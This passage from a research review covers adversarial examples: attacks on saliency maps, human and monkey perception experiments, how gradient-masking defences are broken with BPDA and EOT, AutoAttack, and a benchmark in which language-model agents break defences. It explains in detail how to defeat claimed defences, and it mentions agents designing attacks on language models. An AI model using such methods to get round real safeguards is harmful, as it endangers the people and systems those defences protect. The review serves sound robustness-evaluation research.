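maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with the predicted class unchanged.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of the attack, which reduced the importance of the pixels that had mattered most, moved the centre of the map as far as possible, or concentrated the map on a region the attacker chose. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, small perturbations could dramatically change maps made with simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT without changing the predicted label. Explanations that identify the most influential training images were similarly vulnerable.

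A score equal to the larger of two inputs, a and b, shows how this can happen. If a is 0.51 and b is 0.50, the gradient assigns all the importance to a. If a then falls by 0.01 and b rises by 0.01, all the importance moves to b, although the score is still 0.51. Deep networks have many such switching points, and the attack searches for a nearby one.

Both maps in this example correctly describe how the score responds to very small changes. It would be a mistake to read either one as the reason for the decision, but people do read maps this way. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the map for an indistinguishable image with the same diagnosis highlights a different place, the map is a poor guide even when the diagnosis is right.

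Adversarial training can also improve saliency maps. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes training a digit classifier against attacks on its saliency maps. The maps became much harder to manipulate and clearer on unaltered digits, with little effect on accuracy.

### Whether clear gradients bring robustness

If robust networks have clear gradients, training a network to have clear gradients might make it robust. Noack and colleagues tested this by adding two terms to the ordinary training loss. One rewarded the network when its gradient pointed in the same direction as a target saliency map, and the other penalised large gradients. They took the target maps from an adversarially trained network and smoothed each map by averaging it over noisy copies of the image.

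On CIFAR-10, they attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on large gradients only | 85.41% | 2.51% |
| Target maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 1.84% |
| Target maps from a robustly trained network | 85.69% | 14.25% |
| The same maps with their pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 1.87% |
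| Adversarial training (ℓ2, 80/255) | 90.34% | 25.37% |

Shuffling the maps' pixels removed most of the benefit without lowering clean accuracy, so the content of the maps matters. With other settings the method reached 18.78%, but a network with stronger adversarial training reached 38.4%. These scores might be lower under a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

The useful maps all came from a robust network, so training on them may have just transferred some of that network's robustness to the new one. Noack and colleagues think this isn't the full explanation, partly because the new network sometimes did better than the robust one. On MNIST at a budget of 0.25, the new network scored 41.2% and the robust one 32.1%. That makes pure transfer less likely, but it doesn't establish that interpretability itself causes robustness. Showing that would require target maps that people find clear and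 that were produced without any adversarial training. The closest match in this experiment was smoothed maps from an ordinary network, and they worked no better than shuffled ones.

### Whether a sensible picture explains the model

A saliency map can look right and still be a bad explanation. Srinivas and colleagues note that judging maps by their appearance has encouraged methods whose striking maps do not depend on what the model does. People can also reject an accurate map because it looks wrong. If a network recognises frogs by their green backgrounds, an accurate map will highlight the background, and anyone expecting to see a frog will think the map has failed.

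Tests that measure how much of a map falls on the object have the same weakness, since they rest on the assumption that the network uses the object. They also give conflicting results. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, robust training raised the share of the plain gradient map inside the object's box from 47% to 60%, but the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive importance stayed at 0.33.

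The noisy gradient of an ordinary network may accurately describe a network that relies on patterns people cannot see. Adversarial training makes the gradient clearer by changing the network, so the clearer gradient doesn't explain the original network. Someone who can choose the network and accept lower accuracy can still use a robustly trained one, but explaining a decision that an ordinary network has already made requires a method that works on that network, as the attacks of Casper and colleagues do.

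It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The experiments described here used image classifiers, and much of the evidence depends on people recognising what they see. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, and a gradient with respect to those numbers does not produce a recognisable picture. Attacks are more promising, because people can read a misleading phrase made of ordinary words. Casper and colleagues suggested in 2021 that their approach could extend to text, but when Gorton and Lewis combined adversarial training with sparse autoencoders in 2025, they still worked on image classifiers. The case for using adversarial training to make the language models of 2025 and 2026 easier to inspect therefore rests mostly on an analogy with vision.

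## Comparing what machines and people see

Much of the evidence that robustly trained networks respond to what people see comes from researchers looking at a few pictures. Vision scientists have also tested the idea in controlled experiments, using adversarial methods to find where human and machine vision agree.

The first experiments tested whether attacks made for machines also work on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) explained in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* why the result matters to engineers. If people resist these attacks, a mechanism for resisting them exists, and engineers might be able to copy it. If people don't, it may be better to design systems that stay secure even when their classifier fails.

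### Showing people attacks made for machines

Elsayed and colleagues could not compute gradients through a human brain, so they relied on transfer. They attacked ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates how the eye blurs what lies away from the centre of gaze. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of flickering black-and-white patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The short viewing time led to mistakes even on clean images, which made small effects easier to measure.

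Any noise of this size might make an image harder to recognise, so as a control the team turned each perturbation upside down, which stopped it lining up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped ones worked 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the unflipped perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports this experiment again and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points.

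In another condition, with a budget of 40/255, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the class the attacker was targeting more often than chance.

Elsayed and colleagues found that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit for 50 people sorting cats from dogs, they still made more errors with the attack (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%). The researchers concede that the perturbations may partly hide important details, which could also explain some of the effect in the original experiment.

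They then ran three experiments with smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a given class. The photograph's real content could not decide the answer, because both versions shared it:

| Photograph | The two versions | Question | People | Choices that matched the attack (95% interval) |
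|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Pushed towards "cat"; pushed away from "cat" | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 53–55% |
| Something else | Pushed towards "cat"; same perturbation mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 396 | 55–57% |
| Something else | Pushed towards "cat"; pushed towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat, or a truck? | 389 | 55–57% |

The last experiment is the most convincing because people's choice between the same two images depended on the question they were asked. People might have picked the sharper image in the first experiment and the more distorted one in the second, but neither habit would explain the last result.

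The effect is real but small. At a budget of 2/255, people in the last experiment followed the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the attack. People also made few errors when asked to name an image, even at 16/255. The perturbations can therefore sway a choice between otherwise equally plausible options, but they rarely override what is in the picture. Still, the results suggest that people are somewhat sensitive to non-robust features, the easily reversed patterns that help networks predict labels.

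Other claims of agreement have held up less well. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate how machines would label adversarial images, including patterns resembling television static. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that people were making educated guesses based on superficial clues such as colour and the short list of answers they could choose from. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement dropped to nearly chance.

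### Different pictures that a network treats as the same

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied the reverse of an adversarial example. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same values in some layer of a network as a natural image or sound, but may look or sound quite different to a person. Feather and colleagues made metamers by adjusting random noise until it matched the natural input at the chosen layer, much as Engstrom and colleagues had done to recover images from a representation, but also measured how well people could recognise the results. If a network ignores only differences that don't matter to people, its metamers should be recognisable.

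Participants saw each image, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would score 6.25%. For all ten ordinary networks, they easily recognised metamers from the early layers but scored close to chance on those from the last layers. The networks were tested in two experiments, with 22 and 21 people.

In two experiments with 20 people each, adversarial training made late-layer metamers easier for people to recognise for all five networks tested. Training on random noise of the same size did not have this benefit. The results for speech were mostly similar, although listeners had to pick from 793 words. But even with adversarial training, many late-layer metamers remained hard to recognise.

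More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this came mainly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

A classifier can be robust to small changes without distinguishing the images that people distinguish. For example, small changes barely affect the score of a classifier that adds the values of two pixels, but it gives the same score to a uniform grey image (0.5, 0.5) and to one that is half white and half black (1, 0). In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues exploited this kind of insensitivity by making small changes that altered an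 image's class according to people but did not alter the predictions of networks that were provably robust to those changes. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse at recognising these changes of class. The very high-dimensional confident regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured are another sign that networks group together images that people would not.

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks, which generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary vision network. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, so it seems to remove some quirks specific to one network.

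More recent work is consistent with this. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find altered images that left a network's response unchanged. People classified these images more accurately when they were made for a robust network than when they were made for an ordinary one. *MAME* (2026) uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

### Changing what people report

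If robustly trained networks are sensitive to some of the same image changes as people, attacks designed with them should work better on people than attacks designed with ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose among nine kinds of animal. The largest change allowed in the main comparison had an ℓ2 size of 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 30 would alter each pixel value by about 20 out of 255, and random changes of that size don't interfere with people's recognition.

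Attacks designed with an ordinary network had little effect on people's answers. But when attacks were designed with a network adversarially trained at a perturbation budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Giving people between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing does not explain the result.

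It is less clear that these people were fooled. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, point out, citing Tramèr and colleagues, that an ℓ2 budget above about 20 is enough to paste in a different object. If the network has effectively drawn a dog over a frog, "dog" is a reasonable answer, whether a person or a network gives it. The experiment shows that a robust network can be used to draw a dog that people recognise with relatively little change to the image. This is evidence that people and the network are sensitive to similar changes, but it doesn't show that human vision is fragile.

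### Recordings from monkey visual cortex

Guo and colleagues used much smaller changes, with ℓ2 budgets from 1 to 10, and measured neural activity instead of answers. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. The monkey saw each image for 100 milliseconds, then a grey screen for another 100. Over six days, the team trained a network to predict the responses, made adversarial images to attack it, showed those images to the monkey, and used the new responses to improve the network.

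For site i with response rᵢ, they defined sensitivity as

average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| ] / σᵢ,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images. By this measure, single units near the end of an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites. But the units of two robustly trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The true difference may be larger, because the team could attack the networks directly but had to attack the monkey through an imperfect model.

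A tiny change to an image, with an ℓ2 norm of roughly 2.5 to 4, was enough to make a typical site respond as strongly to its least preferred kind of image as to its most preferred. When changes could have a norm of up to 10, the altered images produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the most preferred images. Fifty people asked to detect the smallest changes, with a norm of up to 1, were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

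So single neurons can be fragile even though perception seems robust. Guo and colleagues called this an apparent paradox and suggested that either perception is less robust than it looks or the brain corrects the errors somewhere. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox if many neurons jointly represent an object's category. Suppose the perceived category depends on the average response of 1,000 equally active neurons. Tripling the response of one of them changes the average by only 0.2%. The robustness of a system's parts therefore doesn't determine whether the whole system is robust.

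Later recordings favour this reply. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used nearly imperceptible changes to images to raise the activity of chosen IT sites in three monkeys while leaving the other recorded sites mostly alone. In the main experiments with combinations of sites, the intended shift averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the side effects. So an attack on one neuron need not disturb its neighbours. The network used to design the changes consistently predicted larger effects than the team measured, so it was an imperfect model of the cortex.

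In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary network with a robustly trained one of the same design. Both predicted the responses of IT neurons to ordinary photographs about equally well. They then used each network to alter photographs in 11 steps meant to gradually raise or lower the firing at a recording site. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one, and in the second it was 0.711 and 0.308. Each figure is an average over only five sites, in areas that respond to faces, but the difference is large. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) also concludes that robust networks are better models of how the brain responds to small changes.

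The advantage may not extend to larger differences between images. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust networks from RobustBench with recordings from monkey visual cortex. The robust networks agreed closely with one another but not with the monkeys.

### When robust networks disagree

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) is the most direct test of whether robust networks classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues searched the outputs of an image generator for "controversial stimuli", images that two networks confidently put in different classes. They used four networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image and no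 time limit.

The four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because every answer agreed with one network in a pair and disagreed with the other. But a network that classified as people do would still have scored about 86% and pulled the others down.

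The fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

These results are compatible with the shared sensitivity found in the other experiments. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs, and these images could be much further away. People still agreed on most of them, so they classify such images in a consistent way that networks do not learn from adversarial training.

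### How much change each can withstand

Even when altered images stay close to the original photograph, people tolerate larger changes than robust networks do. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that the perturbation typically had to be about twice as large for people to make errors at the same rate as the robust network in their study. The gap is far wider for ordinary networks.

The factor of two applies to one type of network and one way of making attacks. To keep the comparison fair, the team designed each attack on one network and tested it on a second, trained from a different random start. Attacking the second network directly would probably take a smaller change and widen the gap. With a better model of human vision, researchers could find smaller changes that work on people, which would narrow the gap.

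## How researchers learned to test a claimed defence

Every figure for robust accuracy depends on how strong the attack was. One successful attack is enough to refute a defence, but confirming one requires showing that no allowed attack succeeds, which is rarely possible for a large network. For years many researchers tested defences with attacks that were too weak, and the field built its testing methods by working out why those tests had failed.

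### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. A defence can make this gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Rounding is a simple way to do it. In the earlier example, an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, could shift the score of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs by 0.96. If the defender rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before classifying, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD can't use it to choose which way to change the input.

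The rounding stops PGD, but an attacker who knows the weights can still move every pixel by 0.031 in the harmful direction. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 31% of them will cross a rounding threshold and change by 0.1. The average change per pixel is still 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, so the score shifts by about 0.96, as it would without the rounding.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three forms of gradient masking that result from a defence's design, and a way to overcome each.

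Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong, either because the defence includes a step like rounding or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the whole defence as usual, but computes the gradient as if the awkward step g were a similar, smooth function. When g changes the image only slightly, the attacker can pretend that it does nothing:

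∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, this gives the attacker the classifier's weights, which are all they need. The forward pass still has to use the real g, because the attack worked much less well, or not at all, when Athalye and colleagues replaced g there too.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Attacks that rely on gradients cannot work through this step directly, so the paper used BPDA, which substitutes a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone, because the network had trained against a weaker attack.

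Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the image or the network, such as the noise that Ye and colleagues added. The remedy is to average the gradient over several draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT):

(1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, tᵢ(x), y),

where tᵢ is the i-th random transformation. One defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs, and its authors considered it "computationally impossible" to attack over many of the possible patterns. Their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. EOT left none.

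Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that clean the image in a long loop. The gradient is a product with one factor for each step, so over 100 steps a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger. The attacker can avoid this by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and searching over z without the loop.

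This last remedy worked only partly against Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with a similar one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version was imperfect and altered them, so the team used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

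### Signs that an attack has failed

Masking often shows up in a defence's own test results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

| Result | Why it suggests a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The many-step attack has more chances to find the same examples |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Someone who knows the parameters can always ignore them |
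| Random search finds examples that the gradient attack missed | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing |
| A larger budget brings no more success | It allows every change that the smaller budget allowed |
| Some accuracy survives an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the whole image |

Even a limited perturbation budget can be large enough to rule out a claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, lets an attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

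These signs can appear even when nobody has tried to build a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading networks that often gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 because the computer could not store numbers closer to those limits. Some of these networks had a gradient of zero, and against another, a larger budget did not always make the attack stronger. A modified loss function solved the problem.

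The same checks can also support a claimed defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients but collapsed under BPDA and black-box attacks. Another lost only a little accuracy, and attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or nearly the strongest, as one would expect if it did not mask its gradients. At a budget of 16/255, though, BPDA sometimes beat the true gradients, so this defence may still mask them somewhat when the changes to the image are large.

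### Four rounds of re-evaluation

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods from seven papers for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. Six were much less effective than believed even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Against attacks designed for each detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

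One of these methods used a second network as the detector. On MNIST it caught 98% of the adversarial digits made by an attack that ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the two networks into a single classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial". Its score was

(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ,

where Z(x)ⱼ is the original classifier's score for class j, and D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm. As long as the top score is positive, the eleventh class wins exactly when there is an alarm. An ordinary attack aimed at one of the first ten classes therefore has to fool both networks. It succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

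The formula keeps the eleventh score on a similar scale to the others, so the combined classifier is easy to attack with gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. By the team's count, their attacks defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. They could not refute the claims for the other two, both forms of adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice.

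These results led more researchers to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they re-tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, they used existing techniques to greatly reduce the accuracy of every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

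One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which values are kept, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at any one point is nearly useless. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. The defence's reported robust accuracy with adversarial training was 50.0%. Their attack reduced it to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves without k-Winners-Take-All.

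Another defence added noise to an image and rejected it if the class scores changed in an unusual way. Standard attacks produce images that are either unusually close to a decision boundary or classified with unusual confidence, and the test could catch both. So Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary photograph xₜ from another class and made the attacked image copy its scores:

minimise over x′: ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²,

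where z(x) is the list of class scores. The defence's authors had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Against this attack, the version with one noise source caught 17% of the images, and when the attack also averaged over the noise it caught none.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't show that every defence of the period was worthless. But they chose the defences before knowing the results, and reported on all of them. They also allow that some of the ideas might work in another form.

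The fourth round dealt with defences that run an optimisation while classifying, to clean the image or adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of them and found that every paper had overestimated its defence's robustness. These are five of the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| What the defence does while classifying | Running time compared with the network alone | Reported robust accuracy | Re-tested | Network alone |
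|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation in one layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Adjusts the image using a hand-designed objective | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Combines the image with a collection of others | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Cleans the image with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Cleans the image using a self-supervised objective | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

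Four of the nine defences made an already robust network weaker. The generative model added 33.7 points to an ordinary network, but adversarial training adds more and does not slow down classification.

The differential-equation defence had failed its test because of a flaw in its original evaluation. That evaluation ran AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used by RobustBench, on the underlying network and then tested the full defence on the resulting images. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original photograph. The underlying network was 53.9% robust, so more than half of the "attacked" images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues attacked every image properly, the defence's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

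### Rules for a fair test

In 2019, between the second and third rounds, Carlini and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide and checklist based on errors in earlier evaluations. They recommended starting a test from a precise threat model that assumes the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle.

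A defender may still keep something secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each image meet this standard, but a fixed random list added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Attackers must also stay within the limits of the claim they are testing. If a defence is claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an example with a larger change does not break it.

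The most important requirement is an adaptive attack, in which the developers of a finished defence try as hard as they can to defeat it. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because those attacks were tuned on other defences. A 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner included an attacker unaware of the defence, to show how weak some detectors were. They later regretted not saying so explicitly, and asked other researchers not to cite the paper in support of testing against such an attacker.

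Many of the guide's other rules are simple checks on the attack:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack succeeds more often, it had not finished.
- If the defence is random, fix the random choices. If the attack still fails, it probably contains a mistake.
- Remove the protective parts of the defence. An attack that fails on what remains is not working.
- Try any new attack on a defence that is already known to be broken.
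- Compare the defence with the accuracy that earlier defences kept under the best later attack, not with what their authors first reported.

Researchers should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a network on half the test images and a second fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them leaves none. The correct figure is

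average over images of [ min over attacks of (1 if the network is right, 0 if not) ],

rather than the lowest of the attacks' separate averages.

Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their code and trained networks. For the ICLR 2018 study, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

The guide warns against treating its checklist as a pass-or-fail test. A useless defence could satisfy every item, while some of the strongest known defences, including adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues tested it, miss at least one. It adds that independent re-evaluation would be worthwhile even if everyone followed its advice. At the time, only one paper re-tested old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

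### Breaking a defence with a minus sign

Sabre, a defence that filters each input before a network classifies it, appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. The paper reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

The published results already contained warning signs. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. In another test, accuracy was 92.66% at a budget of 0.5, which should be impossible. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reports that GPT-4 identified both problems when he gave it the checklist and the paper and pointed it to particular passages and figures.

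In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated an attack on the Sabre authors' own code. The network had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the authors' attack raised this to 100% on the images tested. PGD is supposed to raise the loss. Since it was making the network more accurate, Carlini reversed the direction of each step:

x − α · sign(∇ₓL).

Accuracy fell to about 5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. He does not know why this worked, but suggests that retraining may have left the gradients pointing backwards.

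This was the fourth version of the code that he had broken. The authors changed the defence after each attack, and each time he needed to change only one line:

| Version | What hid the gradient | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BPDA around a filter that already had a useful gradient | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| 2 | Rounding, with a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% |
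| 3 | Rounding, with a gradient of zero | Skipped the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| 4 | Unknown | Reversed the step | 4% |

For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself because the original was not yet public. The first row also shows that the standard remedies can weaken an attack. BPDA replaces a missing gradient with a rough approximation, which is worse than a good gradient where one exists.

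The Sabre team replied that their filter removes noise from clean and attacked inputs alike, and that the higher accuracy under attack only showed that the clean inputs were noisy. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and left attacks designed for Sabre to future work. They also said that attacks without gradients were outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. His argument is stronger, because a threat model limits what an attacker can know and change, not which algorithm they use. The team's explanation about noise also can't explain the fall to 4%.

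### AutoAttack and its limits

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and the results are hard to compare. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which they describe in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. Users have no settings to adjust, so they can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

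The two versions of PGD differ in their loss functions. One uses the ordinary training loss, whose gradient can vanish simply because the network's scores are large. Suppose the correct class leads the next one by 2, and someone multiplies all the scores by 100. The network gives the same answers, but the lead is now 200, so the other class's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the gradient disappears. The other version divides the lead by another difference between scores, so the factor of 100 cancels out.

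Croce and Hein found networks on which some of the four attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well. Even when two attacks had similar success rates, they often fooled the network on different images, so combining them lowered the measured accuracy.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might fool the network on images that AutoAttack failed on. The bound may be close for ordinary adversarially trained networks, because the attacks work well on them. It can be very loose for a defence with unusual components, because a fixed set of attacks can't adjust to them. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a complement to adaptive attacks, not a replacement. It was not designed for defences that run an optimisation while classifying, which is one reason so many of those defences looked more robust than they were.

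*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses an algorithm to choose the combination of attacks instead of picking four by hand. But it builds the combinations from AutoAttack's existing attacks, so it does not solve the problem of testing a defence that requires a new attack.

### Whether the work can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Carlini said in a talk that he could tell within two days whether a defence works. The next question was whether a language model could do the same.

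*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent, meaning a language model that can run code and respond to the results, can break a defence. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to make the defence misclassify the images without changing any of them by more than a set amount. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

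Finding defences to attack was a large part of the work. The March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* describes how its team started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 1,652 that might propose defences. They then picked 211 that certainly proposed defences, had public code and differed enough from one another. After a few hours' effort on each, they could get the code from only 46 to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The 46 papers provided 51 working implementations, and the team added 24 textbook versions, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

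The final results, published at the ICML conference in July 2025, show a large gap between the two groups:

| Attacker | Real defences broken | Textbook defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The March version shows where the agents got stuck. They had to run each defence on an image, obtain a gradient, make a one-step attack and then a many-step attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences. Many failures were ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Other failures came from gradient masking. When a gradient existed but did not lead to adversarial examples, the agents never found the right fix.

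The best possible score is probably below 100%, because the benchmark includes at least one form of adversarial training, and a network trained well in this way can keep more than half its clean accuracy under any known attack. A careful evaluation also needs the strongest attack against a defence, which is harder to find than an attack that breaks the defence by the benchmark's standard.

These models are now well over a year old, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since designed attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, although the agents did much worse without a library of those methods to build on. Tramèr and colleagues were right that one fixed procedure would not be enough, but an agent can read the code and change its attack when the first attempt fails. In 2025, agents could already do this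 for most defences with simple enough code.

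## The same testing rules in privacy, unlearning and language-model safety

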